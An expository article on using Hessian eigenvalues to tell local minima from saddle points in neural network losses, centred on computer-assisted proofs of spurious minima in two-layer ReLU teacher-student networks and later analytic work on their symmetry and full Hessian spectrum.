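# Negative Hessian eigenvalues as a test for spurious minima in neural networks, and the limits of local curvature checks

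## What does the Hessian tell us at a point where the gradient is zero?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training means changing the weights until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones. The loss is a single number that measures how far off the outputs are. Most training uses some form of gradient descent. The gradient is the list of first derivatives of the loss, one for each weight. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way, computes the gradient again at the new point, and repeats. With w for the weights, L for the loss and α for the step size, one step replaces w by

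w − α∇L(w).

Gradient descent stops at a critical point, where the gradient is zero. That point may be a global minimum, a local minimum with much lower ones elsewhere, or a saddle point, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The first derivatives are zero in all three cases, so they cannot distinguish them, but the second derivatives often can. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and the signs of its eigenvalues give a classical test for telling a local minimum from a saddle point. Since 2017, researchers have used this test to prove that some small networks have bad local minima, and that adding neurons turns some of those minima into saddle points.

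A local minimum is a point whose loss is no higher than that of any other point in some region around it. A global minimum has the lowest loss of all. A spurious minimum is a local minimum that is not global. A critical point that is not a local minimum is a saddle point. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) counts local maxima as saddle points too, which is convenient because training should not stop at either.

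### The second-order test

A network with N weights has an N × N Hessian, H, whose entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of the loss with respect to weights i and j. An eigenvector of H is a direction in which H only multiplies vectors by a number, called the eigenvalue. Because H is symmetric, it has N mutually perpendicular eigenvectors with real eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector, positive where the loss bends upwards and negative where it bends downwards.

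The test follows from a Taylor expansion. Take a critical point w, a direction u of length one, and a small distance t. Then

L(w + tu) = L(w) + t ∇L(w)·u + ½t² uᵀHu + R,

where the remainder R is no larger than Bt³/6 if B bounds the third derivatives nearby. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, build their proof on this form of the expansion. The second term vanishes, since the gradient is zero. For small t the t² term outweighs the t³ term, so the sign of uᵀHu decides whether the loss goes up or down in the direction u.

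The eigenvalues of H let us check the curvature in every direction at once. If we write a unit vector u as a combination of the orthonormal eigenvectors with coefficients cᵢ, then the cᵢ² add up to 1 and uᵀHu = Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ². This is a weighted average of the eigenvalues λᵢ, so it is never below the smallest one, and it equals the smallest one when u points along the matching eigenvector.

If every eigenvalue is positive and the smallest is λ, the loss at distance t in any direction exceeds L(w) by at least ½λt² − Bt³/6. This bound is positive for every t between 0 and 3λ/B, so the point is a strict local minimum, meaning that every other point nearby has a higher loss. A larger λ widens the region the argument covers.

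Suppose instead that one eigenvalue is negative, say −μ. A step of length t along its eigenvector changes the loss by at most −½μt² + Bt³/6, which is negative for t below 3μ/B. The eigenvector is therefore a descent direction. Such a point, called a strict saddle, is not a local minimum, even if all the other eigenvalues are positive.

A Hessian with no negative eigenvalues is positive semidefinite. If such a Hessian has a zero eigenvalue, the test is inconclusive, because the t² term of the Taylor expansion vanishes along the corresponding eigenvector, and whether the loss rises or falls in that direction depends on the remainder.

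At a point where the gradient is zero, a single direction u with uᵀHu < 0 is enough to show that the point is not a minimum. Using the Hessian to show that it is a minimum takes more work, because it requires showing that every eigenvalue is positive.

Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, discuss a function of two variables that shows both verdicts:

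f(x, y) = ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y².

A function with gradient (x, y³ − y) has critical points at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Its Hessian is diagonal, so its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, 1 and 3y² − 1.

At (0, 0), f is 0 and the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, so the origin is a strict saddle. A step of 0.1 along x raises f to 0.005, and a step of 0.1 along y lowers it to −0.004975, very near the −0.005 predicted from the Hessian alone. At (0, 1), f is −0.25 and the eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so this point is a strict local minimum. A step of 0.1 along x raises f by 0.005, and a step of 0.1 along y raises it by about 0.011 in one direction and 0.009 in the other, against a prediction of 0.010. The point (0, −1) is also a strict local minimum with the same value of f, and both minima are global.

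Adding a slight tilt, 0.1y, to f moves its two minima to y ≈ −1.05, where the tilted function is about −0.35, and y ≈ 0.95, where it is about −0.15. The second minimum is now spurious because its value is higher. Its Hessian eigenvalues are 1 and about 1.68, both positive, so the test classes it as a strict local minimum, just like the better one.

### Why the sign matters for training

Near a critical point, the gradient is roughly the Hessian H times the displacement from that point. One step of gradient descent with step size α therefore multiplies the displacement along each eigenvector by 1 − αλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. If λ is positive and α is small enough, this factor is between 0 and 1, so the displacement along that eigenvector shrinks. If λ is negative, the factor is above 1 and the displacement grows.

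Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, work through gradient descent on x² − y², whose Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and −2. With a step size of ¼, each step halves x and multiplies y by 3/2. Starting from y = 0.001, y passes 1 after 18 steps, and starting from y = 0.000001, it takes 35. Gradient descent ends at the saddle only if y starts at exactly zero, which has probability zero for a random starting point.

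Lee and colleagues proved that the same holds far more generally. Gradient descent has probability zero of converging to any given strict saddle if the loss is twice continuously differentiable, its gradient changes at a bounded rate, the step size is below the inverse of that bound, and the starting point is drawn from a distribution with a density. By a theorem from dynamical systems, all the points that never leave a neighbourhood of the saddle under gradient descent lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, which has zero volume. Any run that converges to the saddle must land on this surface after finitely many steps. The small step size makes each update smoothly invertible, so the starting points that reach the surface after any given number of steps also have zero volume.

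Later papers relaxed the conditions. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) covers critical points that are not isolated, which matters because the critical points of neural networks often form continuous families. Lee and Simchowitz (2017), in *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points*, extended the result to other methods that use only first derivatives, including block coordinate descent and mirror descent. Muşat and Boumal (2026), in *A non-autonomous center-stable set theorem for saddle avoidance in optimization*, removed the bound on the gradient's rate of change. Their theorem covers constant step sizes and several schedules in which the step size decays to zero, for almost every initial step size. All of these results assume a smoothness that ReLU networks lack at some weights. Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek (2022), in *Gradient descent provably escapes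 saddle points*, recovered most of the conclusion for shallow ReLU networks that fit an affine target.

None of this bounds the time training spends near a saddle. Du and colleagues constructed a smooth function in d dimensions on which gradient descent, even from a random initialisation, passes close to d strict saddles in turn. It arrives nearer to each saddle than to the one before, so each takes longer to escape by a constant factor, and the total time is exponential in d.

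Adding noise helps gradient descent leave saddle points efficiently. Jin and colleagues analysed a version that shifts the weights by a small random vector whenever the gradient is small and no recent step has included noise. They proved that the shifts from which gradient descent would remain stuck form a thin band inside the ball of possible shifts, so a random shift is very unlikely to land there. For losses whose gradient and Hessian both change at a bounded rate, the method finds a point where the gradient is at most ε in size and no Hessian eigenvalue is below zero by more than order √ε. This takes about 1/ε² steps, times a factor that grows only with a power of the logarithm of the dimension. Plain gradient descent needs about 1/ε² steps just to make the gradient small, so leaving saddles adds few steps by comparison. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) gives a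 corresponding result for stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from samples and needs about 1/ε⁴ steps with added noise.

Gradient descent with small steps returns to a strict local minimum from any start close enough to it. It therefore matters whether adding neurons can give a spurious minimum a negative eigenvalue, because gradient descent would then leave that point from almost every nearby start.

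### The teacher-student setting

For most networks, nobody can write down the exact Hessian at a critical point or say what the lowest attainable loss is. Much of the theory concerns a small model in which both are possible.

Its building block is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, the function that returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A neuron with weight vector w takes an input vector x and outputs ReLU(w·x). A fixed network, the teacher, adds up the outputs of k such neurons with weight vectors v₁, …, vₖ, and its sum is the correct label for x. A second network of the same form, the student, has n neurons with adjustable weight vectors w₁, …, wₙ. The inputs have d coordinates, each an independent standard Gaussian. The loss is half the expected squared difference between the two networks:

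L(w₁, …, wₙ) = ½ E[(Σᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x) − Σⱼ ReLU(vⱼ·x))²].

The expectation runs over the whole input distribution, so this is a population loss, not an average over a finite dataset. Most papers assume the teacher vectors are perpendicular and have length one. The student has exact width when n = k and is overparameterised when n > k. Some papers omit the factor ½, which doubles the loss and its Hessian eigenvalues but doesn't change their signs.

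The Gaussian inputs make the loss computable. Multiplying out the square leaves only expectations of products of two ReLUs, and each of these has a closed form. For weight vectors w and v at an angle θ it is

‖w‖‖v‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π.

The loss is therefore a finite sum of such terms, and its gradient and nd × nd Hessian also have explicit formulas. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) showed in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* that the loss is twice continuously differentiable wherever no student neuron is zero. For scale, with six perpendicular teacher neurons of length one, a student whose weights are all zero has a loss of about 3.9.

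When n is at least k, the student can reach zero loss by copying the teacher with k of its neurons and setting any others to zero. If n = k, the student can match the teacher's neurons in any order, which gives k! separate global minima. If n > k, two student neurons can also share one teacher neuron, as αvⱼ and (1 − α)vⱼ for any α between 0 and 1, so the global minima form continuous families. Safran and colleagues proved that every global minimum has one of these forms.

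Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) note in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* that a local minimum is spurious exactly when its loss is positive, since the lowest loss is zero. For a network trained on real data, the lowest attainable loss is generally unknown, so a positive loss at a local minimum doesn't show that the minimum is spurious. The test also fails when the student has fewer neurons than the teacher, because even the best student may then have a positive loss.

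### Four different questions

Researchers may compute a Hessian at a critical point to answer several questions that are easy to confuse. The tilted function above, with minima at y ≈ −1.05 and y ≈ 0.95, shows how these questions differ.

At a point where the gradient is zero, the Hessian's eigenvalues determine whether the point is a local minimum, unless the smallest eigenvalue is zero. Judging whether a minimum is good requires comparing its loss with the lowest attainable loss, which is −0.35 against the minimum's −0.15 in the example, and zero in the teacher-student setting. The Hessian also does not show whether other minima exist. In the example, the second derivatives at y ≈ 0.95 give no information about the deeper minimum two units away. Similarly, a proof that one spurious minimum has become a strict saddle in a wider network does not rule out other spurious minima there.

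Whether training reaches the point depends on its basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training arrives there. For the tilted function, the boundary between the two basins runs through the saddle at y ≈ 0.10. If the starting value of y is uniformly random between −2 and 2 and the steps are small, about 47% of runs end at the spurious minimum. This percentage depends on the whole shape of the function and on the choice of starting points. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, study these last two questions for ReLU students. Instead of examining the Hessian at single points, they solve equations for the overlaps, which are the inner products among student neurons and between student and teacher neurons, and simulate training from thousands of random starts.

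## How did Safran and Shamir prove that spurious minima exist?

Proving that spurious minima exist takes only one example of a point where the gradient is zero, every Hessian eigenvalue is positive and the loss is above zero. Safran and Shamir, who published their proof in 2018, had explicit formulas for the loss, the gradient and the Hessian, but knew of no formula for the points where the gradient is zero. Gradient descent gets very close to such points without landing on them exactly, so the points it finds have a tiny but nonzero gradient and are not critical points.

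Safran and Shamir used a computer-assisted proof. They ran gradient descent until it stalled at a point with clearly positive loss, then proved that a local minimum lies within two millionths of that point. The proof covers 26 network sizes, including exact width (n = k) for every k from 6 to 20 and one extra neuron (n = k + 1) for k = 8 and every k from 10 to 19.

The proof sets d = k and uses the coordinate axes as the teacher neurons. Any other set of k perpendicular unit vectors in that space is a rotated or reflected copy of the axes, so its loss has the same minima.

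### The loss and its derivatives in closed form

The closed form for the average product of two ReLU outputs, f(w, v) = ‖w‖‖v‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π, comes from integrating over the arc of π − θ radians, in the plane of w and v, on which both neurons are active. It equals ‖w‖‖v‖/2 for two vectors in the same direction, ‖w‖‖v‖/2π for perpendicular ones, and zero for opposite ones, which are never active together. In terms of f, the loss is

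L = ½ Σᵢⱼ f(wᵢ, wⱼ) − Σᵢⱼ f(wᵢ, vⱼ) + ½ Σᵢⱼ f(vᵢ, vⱼ).

Write w̄ for w scaled to length one. The gradient of f with respect to w is

(‖v‖ sin θ w̄ + (π − θ) v) / 2π.

Differentiating again needs two more unit vectors in the plane of w and v: p, perpendicular to w on the side of v, and q, perpendicular to v on the side of w. The second derivative with respect to w alone is

h₁(w, v) = (‖v‖ sin θ / 2π‖w‖) (I − w̄w̄ᵀ + ppᵀ),

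and the mixed derivative with respect to w and v is

h₂(w, v) = ((π − θ) I + q v̄ᵀ + p w̄ᵀ) / 2π.

The full Hessian consists of n × n blocks, each of size d × d. The diagonal block for student neuron i is

½I + Σ h₁(wᵢ, wⱼ) − Σ h₁(wᵢ, vⱼ),

where the first sum runs over the other student neurons and the second over the teacher neurons. The off-diagonal block for neurons i and j is h₂(wᵢ, wⱼ).

The matrix h₁ has eigenvalue zero along w, because f grows in proportion to the length of w and so has no curvature in that direction. Its eigenvalue is ‖v‖ sin θ / (2π‖w‖) in directions perpendicular to both w and v, and twice that along p. The teacher terms enter the diagonal block with a minus sign, so they reduce the curvature in directions that turn a student neuron, while the ½I adds curvature. Splitting a neuron in two cancels the ½I in some directions, which is, in brief, why extra neurons help.

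### From a nearly flat point to a true minimum

Let w be the point where gradient descent stopped, ε a bound on the size of the gradient there, λ the smallest Hessian eigenvalue, and B a bound on the third derivatives nearby. The first-order term of the Taylor expansion no longer vanishes, and for every unit direction u

L(w + tu) ≥ L(w) + t (½λt − Bt²/6 − ε).

For very small t the gradient term can win, and the loss may dip slightly below L(w). Once t passes about 2ε/λ the λ term is larger, and the loss stays above L(w) until t approaches 3λ/B, where the cubic term may take over. Lemma 1 of Safran and Shamir uses a radius just past the first crossing:

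r = (3λ − √(9λ² − 25Bε)) / 2B.

The loss is higher at every point on the sphere of radius r around w than at w itself. Because the loss is continuous, it has a lowest point in the closed ball. That point cannot be on the sphere, since the loss is lower at w, so it lies inside the ball and is a local minimum. The lemma requires 9λ² ≥ 25Bε, so that the square root exists, and r must be smaller than the radius within which B is valid.

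When ε is small, the square root is close to 3λ − 25Bε/6λ, and the radius simplifies to

r ≈ 25ε / 12λ.

B no longer appears, so the distance to the true minimum depends only on the size of the gradient and the curvature of the loss in its flattest direction. The factor 25/12 is a little more than 2 because the parabola ½λt² − εt returns to zero at t = 2ε/λ, and the lemma requires a slightly larger radius.

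Lemma 2 shows that the local minimum inside the ball is not global, because the loss cannot fall to zero within such a short distance. If H bounds the size of the Hessian's eigenvalues throughout the ball, the gradient norm there is at most ε + Hr, so the loss changes by at most r(ε + Hr). If L(w) exceeds this amount, the minimum has positive loss and is therefore spurious.

Both H and B have explicit bounds in terms of the longest and shortest student neurons in the ball, with lengths M and m. For unit teacher neurons,

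B = (n / πm²) (√2 (n − 1)(M + m) + k).

B depends on the size of the ball, and the ball's radius r depends on B, so Safran and Shamir first fixed a ball with a radius of one thousandth of the longest neuron's length, computed B for it, and then checked that r was smaller. They also checked that no student neuron could shrink to zero or coincide with another one inside the ball of radius r, because the loss is not three times differentiable at such points.

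### The minimum at six neurons

At n = k = 6, three of 1,000 runs stopped away from a global minimum, all at the same point up to the order of the neurons. Each column below is a student neuron. Because the teacher neurons are the coordinate axes, each entry is also that student neuron's overlap with a teacher neuron.

| | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | w₄ | w₅ | w₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | −0.6015 | 0.3080 | 0.3080 | 0.3080 | 0.3080 | 0.3080 |
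| v₂ | 0.2245 | 0.9867 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 |
| v₃ | 0.2245 | −0.0504 | 0.9867 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 |
| v₄ | 0.2245 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | 0.9867 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 |
| v₅ | 0.2245 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | 0.9867 | −0.0504 |
| v₆ | 0.2245 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | 0.9867 |

Five of the student neurons, w₂ to w₆, each nearly match a teacher neuron. They point about 18° away from it and are slightly too long, with a length of 1.04. The remaining neuron, w₁, should match v₁ but points about 140° away from it and has a length of only 0.78.

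This arrangement can still fit the teacher well because ReLU(z) = ½|z| + ½z. Reversing a neuron leaves the ½|z| part unchanged and flips only the linear part, so a student neuron that points roughly opposite to v₁ has its kink in roughly the right place but the wrong slope. The other five neurons make up the missing slope by each leaning towards v₁. The six neurons' overlaps with v₁ add up to −0.6015 + 5 × 0.3080 = 0.9385, close to the teacher's total of 1. Zimmermann and colleagues use the same identity to split the loss into two parts, and by their formula the remaining error in the linear part contributes only about 0.0005 to the total loss of 0.025. The rest comes from the ½|z| parts, since the leaning neurons have their kinks in slightly wrong places. Huang and colleagues call the way the other neurons make up the slope "compensation" and argue that it stops the reversed neuron from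 flipping back.

The four printed decimals are enough to check one coordinate of the gradient by hand. The gradient with respect to w₁, measured along v₁, has three parts that add up to zero: −0.2716 from the terms proportional to w₁, +0.3823 from the other five student neurons, and −0.1107 from the teacher neuron v₁.

For this point, Safran and Shamir certified a smallest eigenvalue of at least 0.004699 and a radius r of 1.12 × 10⁻⁷. Solving r ≈ 25ε/12λ for the gradient size gives ε ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, consistent with their rule of stopping only when the gradient for each neuron was at most 10⁻⁹. The neuron lengths give B ≈ 59, so Lemma 1 would have worked for any gradient up to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, about 500 times this value. The bound also shows that the loss is higher than at the centre at every distance from about 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁴.

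Lemma 2 holds by a far wider margin, so the smallest eigenvalue is the only number in the proof with little room for error. H is about 29, so the loss can change by at most 4 × 10⁻¹³ inside the ball, and it is 0.025 at the centre.

### Bounding the smallest eigenvalue despite rounding

Standard software computes eigenvalues in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about sixteen digits. The results are usually very accurate, but a proof needs a guarantee, so Safran and Shamir rigorously bounded the error in the software's results.

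Their tool was Weyl's inequality. If two symmetric matrices differ by a matrix of spectral norm at most δ (the spectral norm of a symmetric matrix is its largest eigenvalue in absolute value), then their eigenvalues, listed in order, differ by at most δ each. It therefore suffices to find a matrix whose eigenvalues are known exactly and to bound its distance from the true Hessian. Three sources of error contribute to that distance:

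1. The computer stores a rounded copy of the Hessian. Call the distance between the copy and the true matrix δ₁.
2. The software factorises the copy as UDUᵀ, where D is diagonal and the columns of U are the approximate eigenvectors. The product does not quite reproduce the copy, and δ₂ is the difference.
3. The entries of D would be the exact eigenvalues of UDUᵀ if the columns of U were exactly perpendicular and of length one. Rounding spoils this slightly. Replacing U with the nearest matrix that does have this property gives a matrix whose eigenvalues are exactly the entries of D, and δ₃ bounds the size of this last change.

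By Weyl's inequality, the smallest eigenvalue of the true Hessian is at least the smallest entry of D minus (δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃). If this bound is not positive, the algorithm returns −1 and certifies nothing. Computing the three errors takes only elementary operations, which Safran and Shamir carried out in MATLAB's variable-precision arithmetic, where the user chooses the number of digits. Their formula for δ₃ omits a factor of the largest eigenvalue from its smallest term, but that term is the square of a rounding error, so the omission has no practical effect.

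Variable-precision arithmetic still rounds, but at a much later digit. Zimmermann and colleagues later repeated the method with exact fractions and used Lean, a program that checks proofs, to verify every inequality. They bounded the Hessian from below on a box around the candidate point instead of bounding third derivatives. This showed that the box contains exactly one minimum, which is strict. They also replaced Lemma 2 with a geometric argument. Along a particular line of inputs, one teacher neuron has a kink at a point where every student neuron is smooth for all weights in the box. The two networks therefore cannot be equal, so the loss must be positive.

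Their example has only three teacher neurons in two dimensions, at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°. Safran and Shamir had found no spurious minima with fewer than six neurons, and gradient descent always seemed to reach a global minimum in those cases. The two findings are compatible because the 2018 teacher neurons are all perpendicular to each other, which is impossible for three vectors in a plane.

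### How often gradient descent gets trapped

Safran and Shamir also measured how often gradient descent ended at a spurious minimum, since a minimum that training never reaches would matter little in practice. For every k up to 20 and every n from k to 20, they ran gradient descent 1,000 times with a step size of 0.1. They used Xavier initialisation, drawing each coordinate of each student neuron from a Gaussian with variance 1/k. They treated any final loss below 0.001 as a global minimum. No run finished with a loss between 0.001 and 0.01, so any cut-off in that range would have given the same counts. They applied the two lemmas to the remaining points, checking one point from each group that differed only in the order of neurons and coordinates. Each check took from under a minute to a few hours.

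The table gives the share of runs that ended at a certified spurious minimum, with the average smallest Hessian eigenvalue at those points.

| k | trapped, n = k | smallest eigenvalue | trapped, n = k + 1 | smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0.0047 | none found | – |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.021 | 0.1% | 0.0059 |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.030 | 0.1% | 0.0057 |
| 13 | 73.0% | 0.037 | 1.5% | 0.0015 |
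| 16 | 85.1% | 0.038 | 18.0% | 0.0055 |
| 19 | 93.4% | 0.038 | 49.1% | 0.0077 |
| 20 | 94.0% | 0.038 | not run | – |

At exact width, training runs rarely end in a spurious minimum at k = 6 but nearly always do at k = 20. The average loss at these minima stays small, between 0.020 and 0.033, and tends to be higher in larger networks. Adding one neuron keeps most of the affected runs from ending in spurious minima when k is small, but only about half of them at k = 19. Huang and colleagues, using 10,000 random starts, got a similar result at n = k = 17, where about 13% of their runs reached a global minimum, compared with about 10% for Safran and Shamir.

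The certified shares are slightly too low in three cases because the lemmas failed to verify a few candidates. These made up 0.1% of runs with k = 15 and n = 16, 2.4% with k = 17 and n = 18, and 0.9% with k = n = 20.

A single run found the smallest spurious minimum with an extra neuron, at k = 8 and n = 9. Seven student neurons lie close to seven teacher neurons and tilt towards the eighth, much as at k = 6. The other two point away from the eighth teacher neuron, at angles of about 119° and 160° to it. They are 40° apart, so this is not simply an exact-width minimum with one neuron split into two parallel copies.

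None of the 171,000 runs with two or more extra neurons was trapped. These runs covered all 171 such combinations of k and n up to n = 20. Safran and Shamir conjectured that a sufficiently wide student might have no bad minima, but noted that networks larger than theirs could still have some. Huang and colleagues later found a few trapped cases at n = k + 2.

Finding no spurious minima at a given size is weak evidence that none exist there. If one start in 1,000 led to a spurious minimum, 1,000 runs would all miss it about 37% of the time. This may be why the theorem has no entry for k = 9 and n = 10, which is between two sizes that each had exactly one run end at a spurious minimum.

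The proof has the same limitation, because it certifies only the points that gradient descent reached, one at a time. It does not rule out other minima, such as those with small basins of attraction. Safran and Shamir thought it likely that spurious minima also exist for k above 20, but proving this would take a separate computation for each size. Huang and colleagues instead group the minima into families by how many student neurons point away from their teacher neurons.

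### More input dimensions and random teachers

The theorem so far applies to inputs with exactly k dimensions and perpendicular teacher neurons. Safran and Shamir removed the first restriction by padding. They took a certified point and gave every neuron, student and teacher, d − k extra coordinates equal to zero. This leaves the loss and the size of the gradient unchanged. The Hessian keeps all its old eigenvalues and gains those of an n × n matrix M, repeated once for each extra dimension. The diagonal entries of M are

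½ + Σ ‖wⱼ‖ sin θ / 2π‖wᵢ‖ − Σ ‖vⱼ‖ sin θ / 2π‖wᵢ‖,

with θ in each term the angle between wᵢ and the other vector. The off-diagonal entries are (π − θ)/2π, with θ the angle between the two student neurons.

Every extra dimension contributes the same eigenvalues, so checking d = k + 1 covers every larger d. For the six-neuron minimum, M has five eigenvalues of about 0.20 and one of about 1.70. All are far above 0.0047, so the flattest direction still lies inside the original six dimensions, and the radius r does not change as d grows.

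The second restriction is harder to remove, because the vectors of a randomly drawn teacher are never exactly perpendicular. In high dimensions, though, independent Gaussian vectors are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length. So after a rotation and a rescaling, which do not affect whether spurious minima exist, the loss for a random teacher differs only slightly from the loss for a perpendicular one.

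The sphere argument still works despite such a difference. The loss at the certified minimum is lower than anywhere on the surrounding sphere by a fixed gap, and the loss throughout the ball is above zero by another. Let g be smaller than both gaps. If the new teacher changes the loss by at most g/3 throughout the ball, the loss at the centre is still lower than on the sphere and the ball still contains no global minimum, so it must contain a spurious minimum for the new teacher too. For the 26 sizes in the theorem, a random Gaussian teacher produces a spurious minimum with probability at least 1 − exp(−cd), for some positive constant c, once the dimension d is large enough, though Safran and Shamir did not calculate how large that is.

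## Do the Hessian's eigenvalues differ between good and bad minima?

The eigenvalues hardly differ in large networks of exact width. They are all positive at a global minimum, and also at spurious minima whose loss stays far above zero. As the network grows, the eigenvalues at the two kinds of minima approach the same values. Safran and Shamir's certificates could not show this, because each one bounded only the smallest eigenvalue at a single point. Arjevani and Field (2020), in *Analytic Characterization of the Hessian in Shallow ReLU Models*, computed all the eigenvalues for several infinite families of minima. Their method relies on the symmetry of the teacher-student setting and is easiest to follow with as many inputs as neurons, so we take n = k = d.

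### The symmetry group of a minimum

Let W be the matrix whose rows are the student neurons. Reordering its rows does not change the loss, because the student's output is a sum over neurons. Reordering its columns does not change the loss either, because it has the same effect as reordering the input coordinates, which are independent and have the same distribution. The teacher neurons lie along the coordinate axes, so reordering the coordinates only reorders the terms in the teacher's sum.

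Some of these reorderings leave the matrix unchanged, and together they form its isotropy group. At the global minimum for k = 6 where each student neuron wᵢ equals vᵢ, the matrix is the identity. A reordering leaves the identity unchanged exactly when it permutes the rows and columns in the same way, so the isotropy group has 6! = 720 members.

The spurious minimum at k = 6 has less symmetry, because w₁ is the only neuron that points away from its teacher neuron. Swapping w₃ with w₄ and input 3 with input 4 leaves the matrix unchanged, but doing the same with 1 and 2 moves the entry −0.6015 to a different neuron. Only the 5! = 120 joint reorderings of neurons and inputs 2 to 6 leave the matrix unchanged.

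The number of copies of a minimum is the number of ways to reorder rows and columns, 720 × 720, divided by the size of the group. The global minimum therefore has 720 copies and the spurious one has 4,320. Safran and Shamir's training runs rarely ended at the spurious minimum, even though it has more copies.

In experiments, spurious minima tend to have large symmetry groups. Arjevani and Field (2021), in *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, also made two teacher neurons larger than the rest, and the symmetry of the spurious minima changed to match. No theorem rules out spurious minima without any symmetry, so the results cover only particular families of minima.

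### Solving for the minima at every size

A matrix with the same symmetry as the k = 6 minimum contains only five different numbers, so even at d = 100 there are five unknowns instead of 10,000. The gradient at such a matrix has the same symmetry, so it vanishes when five equations hold. In these equations d appears only as a coefficient that counts neurons of the same kind, so Arjevani and Field could treat it as a real number. They started from infinite d, where every unknown is 0, 1 or −1, and expanded the solution in powers of 1/√d.

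For the family that contains the k = 6 minimum, the reversed neuron's overlap with its own teacher neuron is about −1 + 5.4/d. Each of the other d − 1 neurons has a component of about 2/d along that teacher neuron. These components add up to about 2, the same compensation as at k = 6.

Arjevani (2023), in *Hidden Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, sorts such families into two types. In type II, the overlap between each student neuron and its own teacher neuron tends to +1 as d grows, apart from a fixed number of exceptions. In type I, it tends to −1.

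| Family | Type | Loss for large d |
|---|---|---|
| Global minimum | II | 0 |
| One neuron reversed | II | 0.297/d |
| Two neurons reversed | II | 0.595/d |
| Three neurons reversed | II | 0.892/d |
| All but one reversed | I | tends to 0.18 |
| All reversed | I | tends to 0.18 |

In type II minima, each reversed neuron adds about 0.297/d to the loss. The average loss over training runs might not fall as d grows, because runs in larger networks may end with more neurons reversed.

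The limit of 0.18 is ½ − 1/π, and a short calculation shows where it comes from. When every neuron is reversed, each student neuron is approximately −vᵢ plus 2/d times the sum of all the teacher neurons. On an input x it computes −xᵢ + 2m before the ReLU, where m is the average of the coordinates of x. The student neurons add up to the same vector as the teacher neurons, so the linear halves of the ReLUs agree. The absolute-value halves leave an error of

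½ Σᵢ (|xᵢ − 2m| − |xᵢ|).

Since m is of order 1/√d, each of the d terms is of that order too. Their signs vary, so the sum is of order one, and its variance tends to 1 − 2/π. The loss is half the variance. With a single reversed neuron, the shift inside each absolute value is about 2x₁/d, which is smaller than m by a factor of √d, so the loss falls like 1/d.

Arjevani and Field proved that minima with one neuron reversed, and minima with all neurons reversed, exist for every k ≥ 6 and d ≥ k, whereas Safran and Shamir needed a separate computation for each size.

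### Computing the whole spectrum

If a reordering leaves W unchanged, then moving the weights from W by a matrix U changes the loss by the same amount as moving them by the reordered copy of U. So if U is an eigenvector of the Hessian, every such copy is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, and the eigenvalues fall into large groups of equal values. Using representation theory, the algebra of how symmetries act on vector spaces, we can split the d² dimensions of possible weight changes into a few blocks. For a block that occurs only once, a single test matrix gives the eigenvalue for the whole block. A critical point with all the teacher's symmetry has at most seven distinct eigenvalues, however large d is, and one that singles out a neuron has at most twelve.

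The global minimum shows how this works. Write uᵢⱼ for the change in student neuron i's overlap with teacher neuron j. Because the student neurons are perpendicular and match the teacher's, each diagonal block of the Hessian reduces to ½I. The off-diagonal block for neurons i and j reduces to ¼I plus 1/2π in the two entries (i, j) and (j, i). Multiplying U by the Hessian then gives a matrix whose entry in row i and column j, for i ≠ j, is

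¼uᵢⱼ + ¼cⱼ + uⱼᵢ/2π,

where cⱼ is the sum of column j of U.

Suppose three neurons tilt in a cycle, all by the same small amount: w₁ towards v₂ and away from v₃, w₂ towards v₃ and away from v₁, and w₃ towards v₁ and away from v₂. Each column of U sums to zero and uⱼᵢ = −uᵢⱼ, so U is an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue ¼ − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.091. The same holds for any other three neurons, and these cycles span (d − 1)(d − 2)/2 dimensions.

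Tilts with uⱼᵢ = uᵢⱼ, zeros on the diagonal and column sums of zero have the eigenvalue ¼ + 1/(2π) ≈ 0.409. When all the neurons shift in the same direction, a column sum is of order d, so their errors add up instead of cancelling, and the eigenvalue grows like d/4.

The complete spectrum, up to terms that vanish as d grows, is as follows.

| Eigenvalue | At d = 100 | How many | At d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
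| ¼ − 1/2π | 0.091 | d(d − 1)/2 | 4,950 |
| ¼ | 0.25 | d − 1 | 99 |
| ¼ + 1/2π | 0.409 | d(d − 3)/2 | 4,850 |
| d/2π − 0.35 | 15.6 | 1 | 1 |
| (d + 1)/4 | 25.25 | d − 1 | 99 |
| d/4 + 0.85 | 25.8 | 1 | 1 |

At d = 100, 9,899 of the 10,000 eigenvalues are below 0.5 and the other 101 are above 15. Only these d + 1 eigenvalues grow with d. This spread makes gradient descent slow near the minimum. A step size of 1/25.8 suits the steepest direction, but each step then shrinks the displacement along the flattest directions by only 0.35%.

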